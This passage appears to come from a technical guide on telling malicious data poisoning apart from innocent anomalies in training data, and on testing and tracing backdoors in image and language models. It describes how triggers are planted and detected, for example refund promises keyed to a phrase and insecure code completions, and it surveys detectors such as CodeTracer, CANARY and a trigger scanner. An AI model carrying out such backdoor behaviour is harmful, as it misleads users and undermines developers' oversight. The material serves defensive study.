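Here $F$ is the model, $t$ the target output, and $T_\theta$ an adjustable change to the input, such as a patch whose shape and colours depend on $\theta$. The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the target output. The penalty $R$ rises steeply when the change exceeds a permitted size, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

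The search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of the image made an ImageNet classifier give the target output for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a sentiment classifier's answer for 90% of test reviews.

The total depends on how large a change one allows. On 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, patches succeeded 88% of the time on average, while subtle warping of the image succeeded 32% of the time. Mixing in half of an image from another class succeeded most often, at 99.95%, but a person might also struggle to label the result, so that high rate is weak evidence of a hidden flaw.

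Tao and colleagues attribute the backdoors mainly to the datasets. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The models had probably learned similar misleading details from the same images. However, the experiment measures how the triggers affect models, not how often similar patterns appear in the training data. Because the triggers were created by optimisation, there may be no group of training examples that contains them.

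*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "natural backdoor" differently. Wenger and colleagues searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection, for objects that often appear alongside many other objects. In Open Images, jeans appear in photographs of skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. These photographs are ordinary data if their labels are correct. They produce a backdoor only if someone relabels the ones with jeans as a single unrelated class, as Wenger and colleagues did for research. A reviewer who finds the same object across a flagged group therefore also needs to check whether the labels are wrong.

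### Which of these patterns an embedding check would flag

A pattern can affect a model's answers without standing out in its embeddings. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* by putting the same small grey patch in two versions of CIFAR-10. In one, they added it to 25% of the aeroplane images and left the labels correct, imitating a tag or a calibration chart. In the other, they added it to 10% of all images and relabelled those images "aeroplane", as an attacker might. They trained a network on each version and used the spectral signature test to rank the images in the aeroplane class.

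The test ranked the mislabelled images above the clean ones every time, but its ranking of the correctly labelled images was barely better than chance. Anders and colleagues explain that a patched aeroplane still has wings and a fuselage, so the network can recognise it largely without the patch, whereas in a mislabelled picture of a cat the patch is the only evidence for "aeroplane". This fits the separation condition, because a pattern that the network hardly uses will not move the embeddings far.

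The comparison is not quite fair. The mislabelled group was 10% of all images, which would make up about half of the class they were moved into, compared with a quarter for the other group. It also contained pictures of other objects, which would look unusual among aeroplanes even without a patch. Both networks were also weak, with accuracies below 50%. Even so, a quarter of a class is far more than most poisoning experiments use, and the test could not find the patch.

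The horse tag would probably be similarly hard to detect, at least in the neural network, which barely used it. The skin-lesion patches are hard to detect for another reason. They appear in 46% of the benign images, so even if 2-means separated the patched images perfectly, the two groups would be nearly equal in size, which Chen and colleagues' size test treats as a sign of clean data. The labels are also correct, so retraining without the patched images and then reclassifying them would probably raise no alarm. Comparing sources could reveal the patches more easily if some clinics used the charts and others didn't.

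Embedding checks have also performed poorly on natural triggers. Tao and colleagues found that activation clustering could not distinguish clean inputs from inputs with a natural trigger added. They tested inputs to a finished model, not training examples, but the result suggests that these triggers use features already common in normal data.

Repeated content is much easier to flag. When Anders and colleagues clustered heatmaps for every class in ImageNet, "laptop" had some of the most distinct clusters because it contained many nearly identical pictures of the same computer. "Garbage truck" had a cluster with one shared watermark, and "carton" had watermarks in both Chinese and Latin characters. In "swimming trunks", however, the two most distinct clusters were good examples of the class, and the third showed men's upper bodies. These results come from heatmaps, so they do not show how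 often an embedding check would find the same groups.

*DORA* (2022) used a local outlier score to find unusual feature detectors inside networks trained on ImageNet, and some of these detectors responded to Chinese or Latin watermarks. However, it scored parts of the network, not training examples. Huang and colleagues found a natural backdoor in training data, the repeated birthday cake, by ranking image embeddings. The cake was easier to find than the horse tag because nearly the whole example repeated, not just one corner.

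### Why ordinary text and code form clusters

Text collections contain many passages that people or programs copy without any thought of training a model. A simple calculation shows why these produce false positives. Suppose an encoder represents a document by averaging the vectors of its tokens, and a share $s$ of the tokens is a passage that also appears in many other documents. The document's embedding is

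$$z = s\,b + (1-s)\,r$$

where $b$ is the average vector of the shared passage and $r$ that of the rest. Every document in the group has the same $b$, so the documents differ from one another only in the second term, and their spread shrinks by a factor of $1-s$. If the rest of each document resembles the collection as a whole, whose mean is $\mu$, the group's mean moves away from the collection's by $s(b-\mu)$. The group becomes tighter and moves to one side, as planted groups often do.

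For example, suppose a program file has 500 tokens, and 200 of them are a licence header, the legal notice that states how others may use the code. Then $s$ is 0.4, so files with this header have 60% of the usual spread. A five-token trigger in a file of the same length has an $s$ of only 0.01. If the header and the trigger are equally unlike average code, the header moves the embedding 40 times as far. In real encoders, each token's vector also depends on its neighbours, and a model that has learned a trigger may give it far more weight. But if the encoder was trained on other data, licence headers will probably stand out much more than short triggers.

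Other common sources of false positives work in similar ways.

| Source | What the examples share | Why a check may flag them |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | Almost all of their content | They have unusually close neighbours and may come from one crawl |
| Boilerplate, such as disclaimers and menus | A fixed passage | They form a tight group, often from one website |
| Licence headers and generated code | The opening lines, or the whole layout | They form a tight group, especially if the encoder reads only the start of a file |
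| Annotator templates | A standard opening or closing sentence | Different prompts lead to the same words, and one contractor wrote them |
| Machine translation | The same mistranslations and unusual word order | A batch differs from text by native writers |
| Output from another model | Stock phrases, similar length and layout | The group appears suddenly in one period or from one supplier |

Annotator templates can look particularly suspicious because, like backdoors, they link varied inputs to one fixed output. If a contractor answered the medical questions and ended every answer with "Please consult a doctor", the data would teach the model to add that sentence to medical answers. The medical topic and the added sentence have the same form as a trigger and its target output, although the contractor only wanted to be careful.

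Output from another model can cause the same confusion. If an older chatbot refused every question about a certain medicine, a dataset of its conversations will pair the medicine's name with a refusal. Someone who wanted to stop a model from discussing the medicine could have planted the same examples.

Mixing human and machine writing can also cause a check to flag harmless human responses. RFTC, for example, looks for responses that differ from a reference model's answers. If a model similar to the reference model wrote most of the responses in a dataset, the human responses would match the reference answers least and would probably make up a large share of the false positives.

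Machine translation causes false alarms mainly when a team compares batches. Suppose a supplier machine-translates 2,000 English conversations into Swahili, while the trusted data contains only text by native speakers. A two-sample test will correctly detect a difference between the two sets. If the translations share an odd rendering of a common phrase, a clustering algorithm may also group the conversations that contain it. This is a real flaw in the data and may be worth correcting, but it is not evidence of an attack.

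### Deliberate marks with other purposes

People sometimes plant patterns for reasons other than attack. The owner of a dataset may add a *dataset watermark*, a set of small changes that helps identify models trained on the data. One type adds a faint shift to the images of each class, and the owner later checks whether a suspect model has learned to respond to that shift. Another type is technically a backdoor. The owner adds a secret trigger paired with an unusual output, then gives the trigger to a suspect model and checks whether the output appears.

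A check that flags the second type has correctly found poisoned examples and a backdoor. Whether they are malicious depends on the owner's purpose and on what the trigger does. Even if the purpose is harmless, the model may learn behaviour its developer does not want.

A *canary string* is a long random identifier that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search for the string and remove the benchmark from their training data, since a model that has seen the questions would get a misleadingly high score. They can also ask a finished model to complete the string to see whether it saw the files. Because the files all share a meaningless string, they look like poison with a nonsense trigger, but a canary string in training data probably means that test questions have leaked into it. Privacy researchers also use the word "canary" for made-up secrets they add to training data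 to measure how much a model memorises.

Artists use Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, to protect their work from image generators. Both alter images in ways that are hard for people to see. Glaze changes the style that a model detects in a picture, so that a generator trained on it cannot easily imitate the artist. Nightshade aims to make the model learn a wrong association. For example, it may alter a picture of a dog so that a model extracts features resembling a cat's, even though the picture still looks like a dog to a person.

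An independent encoder may place a Nightshade picture captioned "a dog" near pictures of cats, and the neighbour comparison of Li and colleagues could then flag the mismatch. Nightshade images are poison, and the people who publish them openly want to discourage unauthorised training. The images don't need a hidden trigger, because the damage is meant to appear when anyone asks for a picture of a dog.

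### Known attempts outside the laboratory

The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Goldblum and colleagues mention as an example of poisoning through user feedback. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016, within a day of its release, after users led it to post abusive messages. People discovered the problem by reading the messages. Some of them simply repeated what a user had told Tay to say, so it is unclear how much of the abuse came from learning.

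Carlini and colleagues report that vandalism is common on Wikipedia, and that English Wikipedia makes a snapshot twice a month, which takes nearly a day to complete. Some malicious edits have very likely remained in snapshots that developers used for training. The vandals probably wanted to annoy readers and weren't trying to affect a model.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had bought lapsed domains to poison image datasets. They showed that the attack was practical in a private simulation, where they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000. A model trained on the altered dataset gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, with another 1,000 images, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a chosen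 picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger. By monitoring domains they had bought, they also counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers looked for past attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. In CC3M, for which they had the original images, comparing how the images looked turned up only one such domain with more than ten images. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every request. A stricter comparison, which detects any change to a file, found two more domains. Both still had their original owners, who had let a registration record lapse and had saved the images in a new format.

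Carlini and colleagues had only embeddings of the original LAION-400M images, so they compared those with embeddings of newly downloaded copies. They counted an image as changed if the similarity was below 0.99, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. By this rule, 175 million of about 408 million images had changed by April 2022, and 183 million by August. About three-quarters of all the domains hosted changed images. They examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious.

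More recent reports concern language models and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a defence conference, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cited domains associated with the network.

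This is evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots, but not of poisoned training data. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was never in its training set. To show that the material had affected training, researchers would need to find it in a training set or get the same claims from a model without web access. The article is also a second-hand account.

Nobody discovered any of these cases by finding an anomaly in embeddings. People noticed Tay's messages and Wikipedia's vandalism by reading them, and researchers studied the Pravda network through its websites and the chatbots' citations. Carlini and colleagues did use embeddings to find changed images, but they found no poison this way.

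### What is missing from the record

All of these cases were publicly visible in some way, but a successful backdoor is meant to stay hidden, and a company that finds poison in its private data may prefer not to publish the fact. The small number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many there have been. A team cannot use past cases to estimate the poisoning rate, which it would need to calculate a check's precision.

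Even a careful search can miss many attacks. Suppose Carlini and colleagues had examined 3,000 changed domains chosen at random and found none malicious. At 95% confidence, they could only have concluded that fewer than about 0.1% of the 4.2 million changed domains, or about 4,200, were malicious. Their actual sample was not entirely random, because it included the domains with the most changes. That made it better for finding large attacks but harder to generalise from. It could easily have missed an attacker who controlled a few hundred images on a small domain.

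Intent is even harder to observe. Researchers could explain the horse tags because the photographs came from Flickr, and the skin-lesion patches because doctors recognise calibration charts. They might not be able to explain a logo found only on pictures of horses in a private dataset with no record of its sources. Knowing who changed the data may not reveal intent either. The speculator who bought the domain in CC3M replaced every image on it, as an attacker would have done, but apparently only wanted to show advertisements.

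## Tests of what a flagged group does to a model

A group's unusual position among the embeddings may correlate with a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the group causes unwanted behaviour. Program files with the same licence header can form a tight group without teaching a model anything unwanted. The coloured patches in the skin-lesion images would probably pass several embedding checks, yet they changed a classifier's diagnoses. To find out what a flagged group does, a team has to change the training data and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

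Features inside a model can also correlate with a backdoor's trigger without causing its behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the output language. Disabling certain features did suppress the switch, which is much better evidence of what they do than a correlation with the trigger.

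### Removing the group and retraining

The basic experiment needs a model small enough to train many times.

1. Train or fine-tune the model on all the data.
2. Train it again without the flagged group.
3. Train it again without a random group of the same size, chosen from the other examples.
4. Take clean inputs that none of these models trained on, add the suspected pattern to a copy of each, and compare the models' outputs on both versions.

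The random group is a control. Two training runs never give quite the same model, and removing any 200 examples changes it a little more. The flagged group matters only if removing it has a clearly larger effect than removing the random group. The random examples should resemble the flagged ones in topic and length, or the experiment may only show that a model gets worse at medical questions when it is trained on fewer of them.

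Chen and colleagues' retraining test also removes a group, but its result is based on how the new network labels the removed examples. Comparing behaviour on new inputs can also expose poisoned examples that have correct labels.

Suppose a company has 20,000 customer questions with answers. A check flags 200 questions that contain the phrase "under ledger nine", and many of their answers promise a refund that company policy doesn't allow. The phrase could be a trigger, or it could be the name of an old promotion. The team trains five models on each version of the data, with different random seeds, and asks each model 400 new questions with and without the phrase. The table shows how many answers out of 2,000 promise a refund.

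| Training data | Phrase absent | Phrase present |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 examples | 41 | 1,452 |
| Without 200 random examples | 38 | 1,440 |
| Without the flagged group | 43 | 70 |

When the phrase was present, models trained without the random examples promised a refund 72% of the time, while models trained without the flagged group did so 3.5% of the time.

The error range should reflect the differences between training runs. Suppose the five rates were 65%, 70%, 72%, 75% and 78% without the random examples, and 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 4% and 5% without the flagged group. The variances are 24.5 and 1.25, so the standard error of the difference is

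$$\sqrt{\frac{24.5}{5} + \frac{1.25}{5}} \approx 2.3$$

With so few runs, a 95% range extends about 2.7 standard errors either way, from 62 to 75 points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give a margin of only 2 points, which is too narrow because the 400 answers from one model share that model's quirks.

The models that never saw the flagged group still promised refunds slightly more often when the phrase was present. Unfamiliar text alone can change a model's output, just as the skin-lesion patches changed outputs even after retraining, so the team should repeat the test with an unrelated phrase of the same length.

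A strong effect also doesn't prove that the team has found the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses in backdoored language models. If the team deletes only the examples containing the phrase it tested, it may leave others that contain a variant.

### When removal changes nothing

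Removing a poisoned group may have no visible effect if the check flagged only some of the poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker planted 600 examples and the check flagged 200. The training data would still contain the other 400 after those 200 were removed. If 400 are enough to teach the model the backdoor, the flagged group will look harmless.

The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The team trains one model on trusted data plus the flagged group, and a control model on the same trusted data plus a random group of equal size. If only the first model responds to the pattern, the flagged group is sufficient to teach the response. This test can also fail if the group is too small to teach the response alone, as the smallest group was in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, so it makes sense to run both versions.

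Souly and colleagues' results support using a small test model for simple behaviour, since the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with model size. But a small model may be unable to recognise a trigger such as a writing style, or to produce the target output. For example, a model that can't write working programs can't learn to write programs that work but contain a subtle security hole. If the suspected behaviour requires a skill, the team should first check that the test model has it.

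### Estimating effects without retraining

The experiment above took 15 training runs for one group, and a team may have hundreds. *Influence functions* estimate, without retraining the model, how removing a single training example would change it.

Let $\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples. Giving example $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves this minimum. To a first approximation, it moves at the rate

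$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

Here $\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. $H$ measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in each direction. The loss on some other input $z$ therefore changes at the rate

$$I(z_i; z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

Removing $z_i$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the loss on $z$ is $-I(z_i;z)/n$. If $z$ is a triggered input paired with the bad output, removing the examples that caused the model to learn this output should raise the loss on $z$ the most.

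The estimate can be wrong even for a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would lower the average to 2.5, but the true answer is 2. The error is small when each example is a tiny share of the data, but it becomes large again when a team sums the estimates for a large group. In this model, the estimates for a group that makes up 20% of the data add up to only 80% of the group's true effect.

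In a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody can compute it exactly. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used an approximation called DataInf, which works layer by layer from the gradients. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of nine models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the sentiment of the document, added toxic language, changed a fact, or described a demographic group in a biased way.

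The method fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and estimates each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. It keeps the 20% of examples with the largest influence in either direction, then checks them for the four kinds of harm with tools such as a sentiment classifier and a measure of factual consistency. Detection precision is 85–92% in the abstract, while the detailed results at a poisoning rate of 10% range from 86% to 96%.

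Recall is less clear. For reversed sentiment in the BART-Large model, the reported recall is 93%, but the shortlist contained only 86% of the poisoned examples. The later checks cannot recover examples missing from the shortlist, so the 93% probably counts only the poison that reached it, which would make overall recall about 80%. When an attacker spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence, the reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

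The high precision also depends on how common the poison was. If the BART-Large figures apply to 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are poisoned, the method would flag about 800 poisoned examples and 42 clean ones. If only 10 were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 8 poisoned examples and 73 clean ones, so its precision would be about 10%.

The method also needs the model's parameters and the fine-tuning data, and its second stage looks for harms that the defender already has in mind. The attacks had no trigger, so the damage appeared on ordinary documents. A backdoored model behaves normally on such documents, and the planted examples might have little influence there. To find them, a team would have to measure influence on inputs with the suspected trigger.

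Influence functions are most useful for choosing which groups to leave out when retraining. For Thota and Nilizadeh's smaller models, computing the scores took 14 minutes and ranked every example at once, while a single full retraining run took about 18 minutes.

### Tracing a bad output back to its source

An investigation can also start from a bad output that the model has already produced. Shan and colleagues presented an early method of this kind, Poison Forensics, in 2022. It groups the training examples by their estimated effect on the model, discards groups not associated with the bad output, and repeats these steps until only the examples that seem responsible remain.

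Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, compared it with their own method, CodeTracer, on models that complete program code. CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning files and one report of a bad completion, including the prompt, but not the gradients from training. It has three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the bad completion and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, together with the piece of code responsible.
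2. An encoder turns that piece of code and every function in the training files into embeddings. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the most similar functions.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it has the same unsafe behaviour.

The second stage scores a file $d$ by its most similar function $d_i$:

$$\mathcal{H}(\hat{c}, d) = \max_i\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(\hat{c}), f(d_i)\big)$$

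where $\hat{c}$ is the unsafe code and $f$ is the encoder. Taking the maximum rather than the average keeps one short unsafe function from disappearing in a long file.

The experiments covered three kinds of unsafe code and eight attacks. Seven of the attacks planted 20 files among 80,000 clean ones, and the eighth planted 140.

| Method | Planted files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|
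| Poison Forensics | 17–89% | 68–330 |
| CodeTracer | 0–3% | 25–72 |

Gao and his co-authors think Poison Forensics failed because the planted code did not form a separate cluster. Clustering the models' internal representations also failed. CodeTracer also uses embeddings, but it has a bad completion to compare them with. Finding the files closest to a known piece of code is much easier than finding an odd group without knowing what it contains.

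CodeTracer's false-positive rate rounds to zero, but it often flagged more clean files than planted ones. When it found all 20 planted files and also flagged 40 clean ones, its precision was only 33%. The third stage receives a shortlist of only 500 files, so the false-positive rate for 80,000 files can't exceed 0.63%, whatever they contain. In a test with 8 million clean files, which Gao and colleagues also report as successful, the limit was about 0.006%. The number of clean files a reviewer has to check is more informative than either percentage.

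Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt. The three unsafe habits were passing untrusted input to a page template, switching off certificate checks in web requests, and opening a network service to every connection. All three are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean test files contain enough of them. The third stage looks for unsafe behaviour rather than a trigger, so it may flag a careless programmer's file as readily as an attacker's.

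Removing the flagged files gives better evidence that CodeTracer found the cause. It cut the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%, while removing the files chosen by the other tracing methods left the rates high. Those other removals serve as a rough control, since they show that deleting some suspicious files is not enough, but they don't distinguish planted files from carelessly written ones. To test that difference, a team could remove only the flagged files that contain the suspected trigger, then only those that lack it, and compare the results.

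### CANARY: comparing hidden states

A team may also want to examine the finished model, either because retraining costs too much or because it has no access to the training data. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. For each prompt $x$, CANARY subtracts the base model's hidden state at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into many features of which only a few are active, filters out differences in style. The score is the squared length of what is left:

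$$S(x) = \big\|\,\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x))\big)\big)\big\|^2$$

Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder, and the mask sets the style features to zero. The auditor averages the score over 10 to 30 prompts and compares it with the score of a model whose fine-tuning is known to be harmless. This requires the internal states of both models and a base model that the auditor trusts.

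Parekh fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it harmful. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, CANARY separated contaminated from clean fine-tuning perfectly, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. It gave no signal when the model was fine-tuned on a harmless legal persona or random text at the same rates. These controls are useful because a check that responded to every kind of fine-tuning couldn't confirm a suspicion.

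The abstract reports no false positives on benign fine-tuning. The main text instead gives a rate below 2.5% "by construction", because the alarm threshold is two standard deviations above the clean average. That limit assumes normally distributed scores and is not a count of false alarms. The limit could be wrong for a harmless fine-tune unlike those Parekh used to set the threshold.

CANARY performed worse in two cases. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a contaminated score exceeded a clean one only about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a low-rank adapter, a common fine-tuning method that takes little compute and changes a model in only a few directions, it did so 82–86% of the time. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters. None of the experiments planted a trigger, so CANARY might not detect a backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary prompts. All of these results are Parekh's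 own, and the code is due for release on publication.

### Localize-and-Detect: comparing answers

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) also compares a fine-tuned model with its base, but needs only the models' answers and the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens at each position. The paper studies attacks in which the task itself acts as the trigger. For example, a model might mention a certain country in every short poem it writes.

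For each of 141 tasks, the method gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same text and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. It keeps the three tasks with the largest differences, samples answers to them from both models, and searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

The method reported the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack had worked at least 60% of the time in only 53 of the models, and the method identified the task in 45 of these. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because harmless fine-tuning had taught that model to say "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries. With only 30 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.1% to 17%.

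The number of false alarms depends heavily on the test's design. Testing all 141 tasks instead of the top three flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. In a separate variation, searching for repeated phrases without comparing against the base model flagged 28 of the 30. Ordinary answers repeat many words, and if a team tests enough tasks, some of those words will be common enough to pass the threshold.

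A suspicious group in the training data can narrow this search. If the group consists of requests for short poems, for example, the team knows which task to test and can skip the first stage. When its developers supplied the right task, the method detected 64 of the 108 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in 430 tests of clean models. They also ran it on another 108 poisoned models from the Qwen family.

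### Microsoft's scanner: recovering the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for backdoored language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner prompts the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised and looks for recurring pieces of text. It ranks these as possible triggers by how they change the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier words. The scanner doesn't require retraining or prior knowledge of the trigger or target output, but it needs access to the model's internals to measure attention.

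The method recovered a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write varied insecure code. It is best suited to fixed triggers and could miss one that depends on the context.

One outside study has partly tested the scanner's reliance on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poison in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of it. This is one model, but it suggests that a backdoor can work even when there is little sign that the model memorised the poisoned examples. Neither this test nor the insecure-code result measures how often the scanner reports a trigger in a clean model. A team should count those false alarms on clean models fine-tuned for similar work before relying on a report.

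The scanner's report would be stronger evidence if it matched the training data. If the scanner recovers "under ledger nine" without seeing the data, and the flagged group contains the same phrase, two different methods have found the same pattern. Failing to recover the phrase is much weaker evidence that the group did not create a backdoor.

### A switch without an attacker, and an attacker without a switch

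In the refund example, the experiment shows that the flagged group teaches the model to promise refunds when it sees the phrase. The result would be the same if the phrase named a real promotion that entitled customers to refunds. Natural backdoors also trigger particular behaviors. Better controls or more training runs would make the estimated size of the effect more certain, but they would not reveal why anyone wrote the examples.

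Deliberately planted examples can also have little effect. Sun and colleagues planted examples in the training data of all 108 models, but in 55 of them the attack worked less than 60% of the time. For a task that required long stories, only 3 of 36 attacks exceeded that rate. Someone who retrained a model without the planted examples might see little change and wrongly conclude that nobody had planted them.

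The pattern that a team adds to clean inputs may be only part of the trigger. One backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues built activated only when a prompt both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Another responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to the topic alone, so adding "Harry Potter" to ordinary questions would not have revealed it.

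Similarly, when Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from their list of 141 tasks, their method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

A null result is also weaker when the test uses few prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 30 prompts, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. With 400 prompts the limit falls to about 0.75%, but only for the behaviour the team counted. A test that counts refund promises does not measure whether the same phrase makes the model reveal a customer's address.

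## How a review team should decide whether an anomaly is malicious

In the refund example, the retraining result is enough for the team to leave the 200 flagged examples out of training, but not to decide whether somebody planted them.

The decision whether to train on a group of examples therefore depends on what the group does to a model and how much damage a mistake would cause. Whether someone acted maliciously is a separate question, which depends on where the examples came from and what the person behind them wanted. A team that treats these as one question may keep harmful data because nobody seems guilty, or accuse a careless contractor because the data did harm.

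*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes a process for investigating AI systems after an incident, including incidents with no attacker. The possible causes it lists include poisoning, backdoors, drift, and a null hypothesis in which a model that works as intended produces a harmful output. In one of its examples, a provider traces a model's behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples and treats this as a high-confidence attribution. A review team would still need different evidence to attribute those examples to a person.

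### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and deliberate | Stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" | Keep the group out, alert security staff and recheck everything from the same source |
| Harmful and accidental | Calibration patches that appear only beside benign lesions | Correct the data and fix the process that produced it |
| Harmless and deliberate | An owner's watermark that doesn't change the model's answers | Check the licence and the owner's purpose, then keep or drop the group |
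| Harmless and accidental | A licence header on many program files | Release the group and add the pattern to a list of known ones |

An anomaly can be deliberate without being malicious. *Train in Vain* (2026) studies poison that the owners of a code dataset could add to stop others from training on it without permission. Such code is meant to damage a model, but its owner may have a fair reason, and the fault may lie with the team that copied it. Automatic tools did not distinguish this code from clean code. CodeQL, a program that checks code against a set of rules, raised the same alert on 4.3% of both the clean and the poisoned examples. A classifier trained to recognise the poison flagged all of the clean code at settings that raised its recall. *Train in Vain* treats this as a failure of one classifier, not as proof that the poison is undetectable. To judge motive, a reviewer would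 have to look at the licence and any notice the owner published.

If someone planted too few examples for the backdoor to work, the data may be safe to use, but the team should still treat the attempt as a security incident because the same person may try again.

### The procedure

The order matters because some evidence is easy to lose, and because a reviewer who already suspects a particular supplier will read the examples differently.

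1. Preserve the data and logs. A data engineer who had no part in buying or loading the delivery makes a read-only copy of all of it, including the account logs, the annotators' instructions, and the model and settings that raised the alarm. The engineer computes a hash of every file (a short code that changes if the file does) and gives the list to someone outside the team.
2. Quarantine the group. The same engineer blocks the flagged examples from every training job and checks whether an earlier model has trained on them. Nobody deletes anything or contacts the supplier yet.
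3. Describe the pattern in words. Two reviewers who don't know the source read the examples separately, and each completes the sentence "When the input contains …, the output is …".
4. Search the whole corpus for the pattern. The engineer counts the examples that have both the suspected trigger and the output, only one of them, or neither. The search includes older trusted data and deliveries that nobody has loaded yet.
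5. Look for an innocent process. Someone who knows the subject or the annotation work lists ordinary ways in which the pattern could arise, and what else each would have left in the data.
6. Trace the provenance. Security staff follow the examples back to a file, an account and, if possible, a person, and note any changes after delivery.
7. Test the effect. A machine-learning engineer runs the retraining experiment and gives the sets neutral names, so that whoever scores the answers doesn't know which model is which.
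8. Decide. The person responsible for the model decides whether to train on the group. A panel with members from security, the legal department and outside the data team decides whether someone acted maliciously.
9. Record the verdict. One panel member writes down the evidence on both sides and which new facts would reopen the case.

Few flagged groups need all nine steps. A team with 200 of them can preserve and quarantine them all at once, and it can usually rule out a licence header at step 5, when the search finds the header in trusted data and someone recognises it.

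Before an alarm, teams have to decide what to log, because some tracing methods need records that few teams keep. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data. Gao and colleagues note that methods for finding a malicious participant typically assume somebody stored the training gradients. Developers of code-completion models don't store these gradients.

Keeping an isolated copy of suspicious data as evidence is compatible with a sensible reading of official advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends checking a dataset before taking it in and adds that "suspicious data should not be stored". Following this literally would destroy the evidence needed for steps 3 to 7, but it can sensibly be read to mean that suspicious data should not enter the store from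 which models train.

The team should test the one-sentence description from step 3, for example by giving it to a third person with 20 flagged and 20 ordinary examples, in random order and without the flags. If that person can't use it to tell which examples were flagged, either the description misses what makes the group unusual or the group has no pattern that words can capture.

An innocent explanation should also predict something the team has not yet checked. Suppose someone suggests that a faulty annotation tool gave the stickered stop signs their wrong labels. The tool should then have mislabelled other signs on the same day, including signs with no yellow square. If every other label from that day is correct, the explanation is much weaker.

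Step 6 may end quickly for scraped data. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners point out that web-crawled datasets have no trusted curator to catch malicious edits and no original version to compare a hash against.

### Guarding against an insider

A dishonest colleague could change the logs, offer a convincing innocent explanation or clear the flagged examples. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners recommend recording data changes in a signed, append-only ledger so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. They also recommend that whoever makes each revision sign it. A review team can record its verdicts in the same kind of ledger.

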